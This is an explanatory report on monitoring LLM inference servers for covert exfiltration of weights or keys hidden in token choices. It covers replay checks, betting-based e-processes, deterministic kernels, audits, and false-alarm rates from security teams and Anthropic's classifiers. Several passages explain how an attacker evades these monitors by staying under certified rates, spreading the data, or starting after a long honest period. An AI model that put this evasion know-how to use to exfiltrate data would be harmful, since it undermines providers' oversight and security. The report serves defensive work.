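Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contain a mismatch, so instead of using the simplest bet, that the next response will contain one, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues define seven events using the seeded margin. Each event occurs when a response contains at least one mismatch at a position whose margin is at or above that event's threshold. The first threshold is zero, so any mismatch triggers the first event. For Llama-3.2-3B, the other six thresholds are about 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29.

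In the example with "river", "lake" and "sea", position 1 had a margin of 0.700. If the server returned "river" there instead of "lake", the mismatch would trigger the five events with thresholds up to 0.47. A mismatch at position 2, where the margin was 0.001, would trigger only the first event.

The warden keeps a separate fortune for each of the seven events and averages the fortunes, so the provider doesn't have to guess whether a theft will cause many mismatches at narrow margins or a few at wide ones. Averaging weakens the test only slightly, because the average is always at least one-seventh of the largest fortune. The alarm level is 200, so a single fortune of 1,400 is enough to trigger an alarm.

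### Setting the odds

Fair odds depend on how often each event occurs in honest responses. For each model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest responses to choose the thresholds and another 125 to measure the rates. Using the raw share of responses with an event as the estimate would be risky, because an event that never occurred in 125 responses would get a probability of zero, and its first honest occurrence would look like proof of theft.

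They use an upper confidence limit instead, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit, *q*⁺, is the honest rate at which seeing so few events would have a probability of only 0.005/7, or about 0.07%. The chance that any of the seven limits is below the true rate is then at most 0.5%. For an event that never occurs in *n* calibration responses, the limit solves

(1 − q⁺)ⁿ = 0.005/7.

With 125 responses, *q*⁺ is 5.6%. If three of the 125 responses trigger the event, which is 2.4% of them, *q*⁺ is about 10.3%.

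### Several updates by hand

After each response, the warden multiplies the fortune for an event by

1 + λ · (A − q⁺),

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The stake λ depends only on earlier responses. Before response *j*, the warden estimates the event's current rate as

r = (number of earlier events + ½) / j

and sets

λ = (r − q⁺) / (q⁺ · (1 − q⁺)).

If *r* were the true rate, this stake would make the fortune grow fastest in the long run. The warden sets λ to zero when the formula gives a negative number and caps it at 0.5/*q*⁺, so no single response can cut the fortune by more than half. A poor estimate of *r* can delay detection, but it can't weaken the guarantee against false alarms.

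Suppose *q*⁺ is 10%, so the stake can't exceed 5, and five of the first six responses trigger the event.

| Response | Event? | Estimated rate before it | Stake λ | Factor | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 4.44 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | No | 75% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 50% | 4.44 | 5.00 | 12.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 62.5% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 68.8 |
| 5 | Yes | 70% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 378 |
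| 6 | Yes | 75% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 2,080 |

After response 6, this fortune alone brings the average of the seven to at least 297, so the warden raises an alarm.

In a stream without events, the same fortune falls to 0.56, 0.46, 0.43 and 0.42 over the first four responses. The estimated rate then drops to 10%, the stake becomes zero and the fortune stops shrinking. If the event first occurs at response 6, the fortune doesn't grow because the warden has staked nothing.

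### Why the false-alarm bound holds

The proof has five steps.

1. **No single bet is favourable.** If an honest response triggers the event with probability *q*, the average factor is 1 + λ · (*q* − *q*⁺). This is at most 1 whenever *q* is at most *q*⁺. In the table's first row, an honest rate of exactly 10% gives 0.1 × 5.00 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1. At an honest rate of 2.4%, the average factor is 0.66, so the gambler expects to lose a third of his money.
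2. **The average of the seven fortunes isn't favourable either.** Averaging can't create a profit that none of the seven bets offers, even though the events overlap.
3. **Stopping doesn't help.** Suppose the gambler stops at the first alarm or after *N* responses, whichever comes first. No bet raises the expected fortune, and nothing changes after he stops, so his expected final fortune is at most 1.
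4. **Large fortunes must be rare.** The final fortune is never negative, and it is at least 200 in every run with an alarm. Therefore 200 × Pr(alarm within *N* responses) ≤ 1, and the probability is at most 0.5%.
5. **The limit doesn't depend on *N*.** It is the same for a thousand responses or a trillion, so it also applies to monitoring that never ends.

The first step fails if calibration set the limit too low, which has a probability of at most 0.5%. Adding the bounds on the two steps' failure probabilities gives the 1% bound.

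Steps 3 to 5 prove Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) calls it a workhorse of sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) uses a similar argument but replaces Markov's inequality, the rule behind step 4, with an exact equality. The result is a "Ville's equality", which implies Ville's inequality.

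The proof holds however mismatches cluster within a response, because each response counts only once per event. Responses don't have to be independent either. But the chance of an event, given everything before it, must be at most *q*⁺ at every response, so a low long-run average isn't enough.

### What calibration costs

The method works with any number of calibration responses, but a small set gives loose limits. The last column of the table shows how many consecutive responses, starting with the first one monitored, would have to trigger an event before that event's fortune alone caused an alarm.

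| Calibration responses without the event | Certified honest rate | Events in a row needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5.6% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.72% | 2 |
| About 7,240 | 0.1% | 2 |
| About 72,400 | 0.01% | 1 |

The service in the running example produces 7,240 responses in just over a second, so collecting that many is not a problem. However, the provider has to be sure that all of them are honest, and the event must not occur in any of them. If the event's true rate among honest responses were 0.1%, it would almost certainly occur at least once. Even at a true rate of 0.01%, the chance that it never occurs in the set is only about 48%.

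An attacker can hide in the gap between the true honest rate and the certified upper bound. Suppose an event occurs in 2.4% of honest responses, but calibration certifies only that the rate is at most 10%. If an attacker raises the rate to 9%, the warden has no profitable bet, however long it watches. If the rate rises to 11%, the warden's fortune grows slowly but still reaches 1,400 after roughly 13,000 responses, or about two seconds of the service's traffic. A warden with that much data therefore gains far more from a tighter certified bound than from a longer wait.

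Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the test also counts only whether an event occurred, not how far the response departs from the replay, so a hundred wide mismatches in one response count the same as a single one. If the certified rate is 5.6% and honest responses trigger no events, an attacker could heavily alter one response in 20 without building up evidence. A provider would need a second check for heavily altered responses, with its own share of the false-alarm allowance.

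### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the e-process on the two dense models and two mixture-of-experts models whose mismatch rates they had measured. They used 250 prompts for calibration and another 250 for testing. Each test prompt had one honest response and one for each attack setting. They then drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting, sampling with replacement from the 250 test responses.

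The e-process raised no alarm in any of the honest streams. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it raised one in every attack stream, usually within 15 responses. The last column of the table estimates how much an attacker could have sent by the median alarm, using the leakage rate multiplied by the average length of an honest response.

| Model, attacker without the seed | Hidden data, bits per token | Median response at first alarm | Hidden data sent by then |
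|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | About 130 bits |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | About 500 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | About 740 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | About 470 bits |

These alarms would stop a theft of the weights very early, but on three of the four models they would come too late to protect a 256-bit key. The estimated leakage rates assume ideal conditions, so the real amounts could be smaller.

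An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to detect. The next table shows, for each model, the share of streams with an alarm at three leakage rates.

| Model, attacker with the seed | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 45.9% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
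| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

On the dense models, the warden caught the attacker at higher leakage rates. For Qwen3-32B, the median first alarm came at response 85 at the middle rate and at response 30 at the highest. On the mixture-of-experts models, honest responses contained more mismatches at wide margins, which raised the certified rates and made the attacker harder to detect.

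If an attacker could sustain 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the service in the running example would leak about 950 MB a day. Stealing 1 TB would take almost three years, by which time the weights may be obsolete. But the 250 responses in a stream would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys.

These rates assume that the attacker's accomplice receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with each answer. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and the tested attacks would fail without them, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that an attacker could still send data more slowly.

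The service produces 250 responses in less than a twentieth of a second, so a stream without an alarm is weak evidence of what would happen over a day. Running the test for longer will almost certainly produce an alarm if the attack keeps some event above its certified rate, but won't help otherwise. The alarm rates in the table can't distinguish these cases.

### How much the absence of false alarms proves

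On the honest streams, with the responses in their original order, the highest fortune on any model was about 1.16, far below the alarm level of 200.

The 4,000 honest streams are much weaker evidence than 4,000 separate runs would be, because all 1,000 streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses and the same calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that the streams measure sensitivity to resampling and order within a fixed set, and are not independent runs. In effect, there were four independent honest streams, one per model. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, there would be about a 66% chance of seeing no false alarm in four streams. The case for the 1% bound therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

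The proof also suggests why false alarms should be rarer than the bound allows. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) identifies three reasons why the usual alarm level is stricter than necessary when monitoring ends after a fixed time. One is that the fortune is expected to decline on honest data, and the expected decline is large here because the certified rates are well above the observed ones. A provider that commits to a fixed period can use a lower alarm level and detect theft sooner, but it may lose the guarantee if it keeps monitoring beyond that period.

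### The alarm at the first dangerous token

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared the e-process with the alarm from the previous section, which goes off at the first "dangerous" token. Rinberg and colleagues, who proposed that label, also defined two milder ones. A token is "safe" if its fixed-seed sampling likelihood is high enough, and "suspicious" if its likelihood is lower but it ranks among the model's leading candidates before the seed's offsets are added. At the settings used in the comparison, a token that differs from the prescribed one is still safe if its score is less than about 3.5 below the prescribed token's score.

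The rule raised an alarm in 98.4% to 100% of honest streams but in none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. On three models, it raised an alarm in every stream from the attacker with the seed, but those alarms don't distinguish attacks from honest streams, which triggered the rule about as often.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the test raised an alarm in 63.1% of streams at the lowest leakage rate and in 98.4% of honest streams. This difference is probably due to chance, because given how the streams were drawn, 63.1% corresponds to one response with a dangerous token among the 250, and 98.4% to about four.

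The comparison shows that this alarm rule is unusable, but Rinberg and colleagues never proposed it. They left pooling and escalation to each provider because they didn't want to assume how an attacker would spread the data. They also claimed no limit on false alarms over a stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say so, and describe the first-dangerous-token rule as their own way of completing the method.

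A fairer comparison would also use the suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest logging these tokens and looking for patterns, or slowing down users or GPUs in proportion to how many they produce. The attacker without the seed produced many mismatches that the classifier labelled suspicious, so counting them might have revealed the attack, but the experiment didn't test this.

A provider could also combine the two methods by treating "contains a dangerous token" as another event, certifying its honest rate and betting on it with the same protection against false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to bet directly on the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. They expect this to detect lower leakage rates by an attacker who has the seed.

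### When the guarantee fails

The 1% bound applies only if the server was honest during calibration and the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts have not changed since.

A change in what users ask for could break the guarantee. Suppose an event has a certified rate of 10%, but 20% of honest responses to a new group of customers trigger it. If the change is present from the start of monitoring, the fortune grows by about 4.5% per response on average and reaches 1,400 after roughly 160 responses. A false alarm is then almost certain, although nothing is wrong with the server. A software update or a busy hour could have the same effect.

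Loose calibration gives some protection against a rise in the honest rate. If that rate rises from 2.4% to 9%, a warden with a certified rate of 10% still meets its bound. A warden with a certified rate of 0.1% for a rare event would be far more sensitive to both theft and harmless changes. A provider could calibrate separately for different kinds of prompt, but each kind would need its own set of trusted responses.

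The experiment didn't test any of these changes. The calibration and test prompts came from the same collection of chats, the server handled one request at a time, and all the responses used the same sampling seed.

It also didn't test a theft that begins after a long honest period, since every attack started with the first response. The estimated rate *r* uses the whole history, so a long honest record makes the warden slow to start betting. Suppose an event with a certified rate of 10% occurs in 2% of responses for 30 days, and an attack then raises its rate to 50%. The running estimate won't pass 10% until six days into the attack, and the warden stakes nothing before then. After an honest year, the delay would be 73 days.

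*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) addresses this problem by starting a new e-process at every observation and summing their values, so the sum always includes a recent e-process without a long honest history. An e-detector with alarm level 1/α ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. The tradeoff is that it does not limit the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

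In the running example, an alarm level of 200 would then guarantee an average of only 200 honest responses before a false alarm. To allow about one false alarm a year, the provider would need a level of about 183 billion. Fortunes grow exponentially during an attack, so once that growth is steady, reaching the higher level takes only about five times as many responses as reaching 200.

### A sequential audit of token billing

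Betting tests can also catch providers that overcharge. Most providers charge by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one, and the customer, who sees only the text, couldn't tell.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit for detecting providers that report more tokens than they used. The auditor sends a prompt, receives the text and the reported token count, and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate the average number of tokens the model would use for that text. The auditor starts with a fortune of 1 and multiplies it after each response by 1 + λ · *E*, where *E* is the reported count minus the estimate and λ sets the size of the bet. *E* averages zero for an honest provider, so the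 bet is fair. The auditor flags the provider if the fortune exceeds 20, which limits the chance of ever flagging an honest provider to 5%.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the auditor used a λ of 0.07. If the provider added exactly one token to every output and *E* had no random variation, each output would multiply the fortune by 1.07, and the auditor would flag the provider after 45 outputs. In the experiments, which used several ways of adding tokens, the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 outputs.

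Artola Velasco and colleagues also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each of three models, with up to 100 outputs per audit. None produced a false flag. These audits are better evidence than the resampled streams above because each one queried the provider anew. If the audits are independent, 150 without a false flag show with 95% confidence that the rate for an audit of this length is below about 2%. The researchers suggest that the rate is so far below the 5% limit because Ville's inequality is conservative.

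The billing audit needs no certified honest rate, because an honest provider's average difference is zero by design, but it still needs honest data to set λ. The proof requires that the fortune never become negative, so λ must be small enough for the most extreme honest output. Artola Velasco and colleagues chose λ from 400 honest outputs per model, and a more extreme honest output later could break the guarantee.

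They also tested the audit when the provider served a compressed version of the model, so the auditor's copy differed slightly. The audit still worked well because it checks only the average number of tokens, while a warden has to decide whether individual token choices could be legitimate.

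## Experiments that remove the numerical noise

Every test described so far allows some mismatches in honest responses, and a seed-aware attacker can disguise exfiltration as these mismatches. If a verifier could reproduce honest responses exactly, a single mismatch would prove a fault or tampering, and the provider would not need to set a threshold. A provider can try to make responses reproducible by having the server compute each one the same way under any load, or by recording the conditions of each computation and recreating them later.

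### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a chip and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Honest replays differ mainly because standard kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a given response in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

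For matrix multiplication, the lab divided the work the same way for every batch size. Attention, the step that draws on earlier tokens in the text, was harder because its sums grow with the text. To keep its cores busy, a chip might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 at one load and use a different number of groups at another. The lab instead fixed the group size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always split into three groups of 256 and one of 232, and the partial sums stay the same.

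The order must also stay the same whether the chip processes a token alone, as in generation, or together with the rest of the text, as in replay. Otherwise the warden's single-pass check would still find mismatches in honest responses.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on training software that recomputes a model's answers in one pass, much as a warden would. With standard settings, the recomputed probability was identical to the last bit for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, although most such differences are too small to change the chosen token. With the Detent system, every probability matched. Seeded answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also came out identical in different batches. Exact replay would therefore help most where the statistical tests are weakest, since Qwen3-30B-A3B is the mixture-of-experts model on which the e-process never detected the seed-aware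 attacker.

### What exact serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with faster attention took 42. The overhead of about 60% that circulated in 2025 probably comes from the 42-second run. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and an average of 34.35% for SGLang, another serving program.

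Larger deployments in 2026 gave much worse results. Xin and colleagues served Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 chips.

| Deterministic system | Measure | Multiple of standard serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Time for 1,000 requests | 1.6 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Latency per output token | 1.59–6.34 |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Latency per output token | 2.83–10.3 |
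| Detent, 2026 | Latency per output token | 1.04–1.17 |

These multiples don't translate directly into extra hardware, because the tests included loads up to the standard server's peak, at which a slower server builds up a queue. In a separate measurement, a single generation step in SGLang's deterministic mode took only 1.36 to 2.00 times as long as normal. Xin and colleagues have a stake in the comparison, since Detent competes with both modes.

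Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) also have a competing system, BlockLock. They found that vLLM's mode took 2.15 to 2.22 times as long as BlockLock for the same work. BlockLock keeps standard kernels but fixes the batch size and pads prompts to set lengths, which added less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch. It guarantees identical output only while those settings stay fixed.

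Much of the slowdown comes from giving up kernels that manufacturers have tuned for speed. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of it to matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that the batch-invariant version's peak speed was 63% lower on the GPU used in its tests.

*LLM-42* also found that a single request needing deterministic output forced a whole batch of 11 onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. A warden can't avoid this slowdown by using deterministic mode only for the responses it plans to check, because an attacker on the server would then know which responses to avoid when exfiltrating weights.

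The overhead may keep falling. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels used for its V4 models. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature and gives no overhead figure.

### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the fast kernels in place. Standard kernels usually give the same result when the batch size and everything else about the computation are the same. A verifier that knows those conditions can therefore reproduce the rounding errors instead of preventing them. Cankaya lists five things to record:

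- the exact type of chip
- the model weights, in the number format used for serving
- how the server divides the model among chips, separately for reading prompts and generating text
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every pass through the model

If a server reads some prompts and generates responses to others in the same pass, the log must also include each request's stage and length. The list covers only the numerical calculation, so a warden also needs the seed and sampling settings.

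Cankaya tested unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on several Nvidia chips, including the A100, H100, H200 and L40S, with models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with some models that stored their weights as low-precision integers. He traced those exceptions to atomic additions, in which cores add their partial results to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on small, unlogged timing differences. Qwen3-8B in one 4-bit format gave identical results with one kernel but varying results with another that used atomic additions.

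These additions were the only source of true randomness that Cankaya found, but Qi and colleagues found variation in the default attention software. When they ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 at a batch size of one, the answers differed. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens. The variation stopped when they disabled that software. A provider therefore has to test every kernel it uses before treating a mismatch as proof of tampering.

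The claim of no performance loss is based on reasoning rather than a speed comparison. Cankaya used none of the settings that slow a server down, and logging one number per pass should add very little work. Most of the extra work falls to the verifier, which on real chips would probably have to repeat the generation token by token at the original batch size, losing the speed advantage of single-pass replay.

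Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. For the parts of Qwen3-4B he tested, it matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly, except for some short texts on the H100. He estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day from a large model would need about three high-end processors for the raw arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to imitate the chips as well.

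His estimate assumes 50 batches of 64 sequences, or 3,200 sequences in total. The earlier 96% chance of exposing misreporting in 0.1% of records assumes that these sequences are independent draws. If an attacker instead misreported every record in 0.1% of the batches and none in the rest, the auditor would have only 50 independent draws and about a 5% chance of catching the misreporting.

Recording the batch size also leaves an attacker some choice of tokens, because a compromised server controls its own batches and each batch size it can plausibly use or report may allow a different token at a near-tie. Batch-invariant kernels remove that choice by making the output independent of batch size. Cankaya points out that an auditor can then no longer use the output to detect extra work hidden in a batch, but for a warden looking for hidden data, removing the attacker's choice matters more.

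### The value of having no false positives

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor can do a lot with a weak detector that never raises a false alarm. The framework helps customers who suspect that a provider is secretly running a cheaper model or overstating token counts. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the server returns each answer with a cryptographic commitment to its internal results. The auditor reveals itself and demands a proof only after receiving the commitment. The server produces the proof by verifiable computation, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the model.

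In their example, the server cheats on 10% of requests, and the detector catches only 1% of bad responses but never flags a good one. Each audit then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% chance of exposing the server. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, the auditor needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 audits.

If the detector also flags 0.1% of good responses, an honest server has a 95% chance of drawing at least one flag in 3,000 audits, so a single flag is no longer proof of cheating. The auditor has to count flags instead, and would expect 3 from the honest server and 5.7 from the cheating one. Those totals are too close to separate reliably.

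The last column of the table shows how many audits are needed to catch the cheating server with 95% probability while keeping the chance of accusing an honest one at 5%.

| Share of requests affected | Audits needed, no false positives | Audits needed, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | About 130 million |

If an attacker cheats a tenth as often, the auditor needs ten times as many checks when there are no false positives, but eventually about a hundred times as many when there are, because the signal shrinks while the rate of false flags stays the same. The last column also assumes that the auditor knows the honest rate exactly and that no software update changes it.

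The detector that Guo and colleagues built tolerates numerical noise. It compares the server's committed results with a high-precision calculation and flags a response if too many positions differ widely. They report a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 requests, but they estimated this by fitting a curve to the extreme scores. They tested only thousands of honest requests, none of which was flagged. Even 3,000 independent requests without a flag would show only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

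To protect honest servers, they tolerate up to three flags per server in 3,000 daily audits. That reduces the chance of catching the cheating server from about 95% to 35% a day, if each audit has a 0.1% chance of flagging it. The server would almost certainly be caught within a month, which may be soon enough for a billing dispute but too late to stop a fast theft of weights.

The audits took little compute overall because Guo and colleagues ran so few of them. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, but ordinary serving slowed by at most 1%.

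A warden can't use IMMACULATE without changes. The auditor checks only answers to its own requests, so it would miss data that a compromised server hides in answers to an accomplice. The server also draws its own random numbers, which lets an attacker control the seeds, and a warden must prevent that. But IMMACULATE's arithmetic applies to a warden that picks responses at random from all traffic.

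If replay is exact and the attacker can't influence the seed or the logs, any altered token is a mismatch, so the detection rate is close to 100%. In the running example of 500 million responses a day, about 600 audits would have a 95% chance of detecting the 200-day theft that fills 0.5% of responses. Spreading the theft over every response helps the attacker evade a statistical test, but here it would make the theft easier to catch, since the first audit would expose it. Even if only one response in a million carried hidden data, 3 million audits would be enough, or 0.6% of a day's traffic.

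A random audit will probably still miss a 256-bit key that fits in one response. To catch it, the provider would have to replay every response before sending it. With single-pass replay, this would take roughly a tenth to a third as much computing as generating the responses, in addition to the overhead of deterministic serving.

### Keeping production and replay identical

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison is enough when the model, software and chip are fixed, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real deployments mix chips and software. This objection is strongest for customers comparing different providers. A provider checking its own servers can match each response to suitable hardware, and it may not need an exact copy of every machine. In Cankaya's tests, which covered only Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, while the A100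 differed from both.

Software updates are harder to manage. Cankaya found that moving between two older versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, but a later update changed nothing on the A100. A provider would have to update the verifier whenever it updates production, or keep old versions to replay old responses. This need for matching software conflicts with the earlier advice to secure the verifier by running simpler code or a copy that predates the break-in, since either may round differently. Cankaya's emulator could avoid the conflict, but someone would have to extend it for each new kernel.

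Speculative decoding is another gap because checking several drafted tokens at once changes the shape of the calculation. vLLM's public list of planned work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), still included support for speculative decoding in August 2026, with the comment "this might be hard". In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a test that should have produced the same text with and without speculative decoding but sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 chips, even with batch invariance switched on.

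Early versions of the deterministic modes also had more basic faults. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's initial implementation on several small models, none of which was batch-invariant on their machines. If a warden flags every mismatch, even one mismatch in 10 million honestly generated tokens would produce 25,000 false alarms a day in the running example, or fewer if some responses contained several mismatches. The provider would then need a threshold again, though it could be much stricter than current noise allows.

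Exact replay still needs trusted logs and seeds, because the verifier accepts whatever they prescribe.

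## Deployed monitors: tolerated alarm rates and the steps from alarm to investigation

As of October 2026, no AI company appears to have published false-alarm figures for a replay check on live traffic. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", so someone has probably run such a check, but they do not report whether it raised any alarms.

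The closest recent figure comes from a test in *ReplayAudit* (2026), which describes a way to audit outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by replaying the training steps with deterministic arithmetic. The method raised no false alarms on 15,000 clean records. Even if those records are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below 0.02%. That still allows up to 100,000 false alarms a day in the running example of 500 million responses.

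The best evidence about live monitoring comes from security teams that handle other kinds of alarm and from the filters that AI companies use against harmful requests.

### What security teams do with false alarms

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks and decides which alarms need a response. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts in these centres see their tools, and argued that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout and help analysts react promptly. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured false-positive rate.

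Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day. Over the same period, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks, about one for every 10 million alerts.

The other alerts weren't all errors. Some may have been responses to real attacks that failed. Others may have been benign triggers, in which a tool correctly detects the activity it looks for but the activity is harmless. A warden that flags a serving bug also produces a benign trigger. No team could investigate 79,000 alerts a day by hand, whatever their causes.

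*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect analysts' work by asking participants to judge whether simulated alarms were real. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. These percentages are shares of alarms, not of honest traffic. In the running example, where one response in a million contains hidden data, 50% of a warden's alarms would be false at a false-positive rate of about 1 in a million responses, and 86% would be false at about 6 in a million.

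The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision (the share of alarms accepted as real that were real) and took 40% longer. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the real alarms they recognised.

Precision may have fallen because a smaller share of the alarms were real, not because the analysts became careless. If analysts accept 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, 80% of the alarms they accept will be real when half of all alarms are real, but only 39% will be when 14% are, even though the analysts are just as skilful. The extra time they took is better evidence than the fall in precision that false alarms made the work harder.

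The experiment gives little support to Axelsson's assumption that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. But it measured performance on a set task, so it can't show how people react after months of false alarms. Its share of false alarms was also far lower than in the running example, where 9,999 of every 10,000 alarms from a warden with a 1% false-positive rate would be false.

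### Filters on live AI traffic

Anthropic has published alarm rates for a different kind of monitor. Its Constitutional Classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, mainly to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original 2025 system refused 0.38% of production queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran it for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores live traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with earlier designs, including their rebuilt version of the 2025 system. The vulnerabilities in the table are attacks that obtained detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

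| System | Compute cost, relative to first row | Vulnerabilities found per million attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe inside the model, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

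Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is about 32%. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

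At that rate, the service in the running example would refuse 250,000 queries a day. This may be acceptable when a false alarm leaves one query unanswered, but not when each alarm starts an investigation.

The two-stage design is more useful to a warden than the rate. The probe, a calculation on the model's internal state that takes little compute, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which refused about 1% of what it received. A flag from the probe only leads to another check, so the probe can have a high false-positive rate without annoying many users.

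A warden could work in the same way, using single-pass replay first and then, for flagged responses, an exact replay that recreates the original chip and batch size. If it audited 10% of the running example's traffic and flagged 1% of those responses, it would need about 500,000 exact replays a day, or 0.1% of traffic. Each would take more resources than an ordinary replay, but they would clear most of the flags caused by numerical noise before a person saw them. Because the exact replay would only check flagged responses, it wouldn't help against an attacker who stays within the near-ties that the first check tolerates.

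A threshold can also produce a different refusal rate on live traffic than on the data used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the systems in the first two rows so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. An upward shift could instead give a warden more than twice as many false alarms as planned.

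These false alarms, like a warden's, can affect some users more than others. In an earlier test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

None of this shows how well a warden would detect exfiltration. A person can read a flagged conversation and judge whether it is harmful, but text with hidden data may look ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues could also estimate how well their system resists attacks because people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. A provider could test a warden in a similar way by commissioning a team to try to send random data through a deliberately compromised server.

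### Limits on outbound bandwidth

In May 2025, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a system, among the measures it had introduced to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the controls were meant to prevent anyone from stealing the entire set of weights. At the time, the company expected that the limits would eventually make such a theft very difficult to complete undetected.

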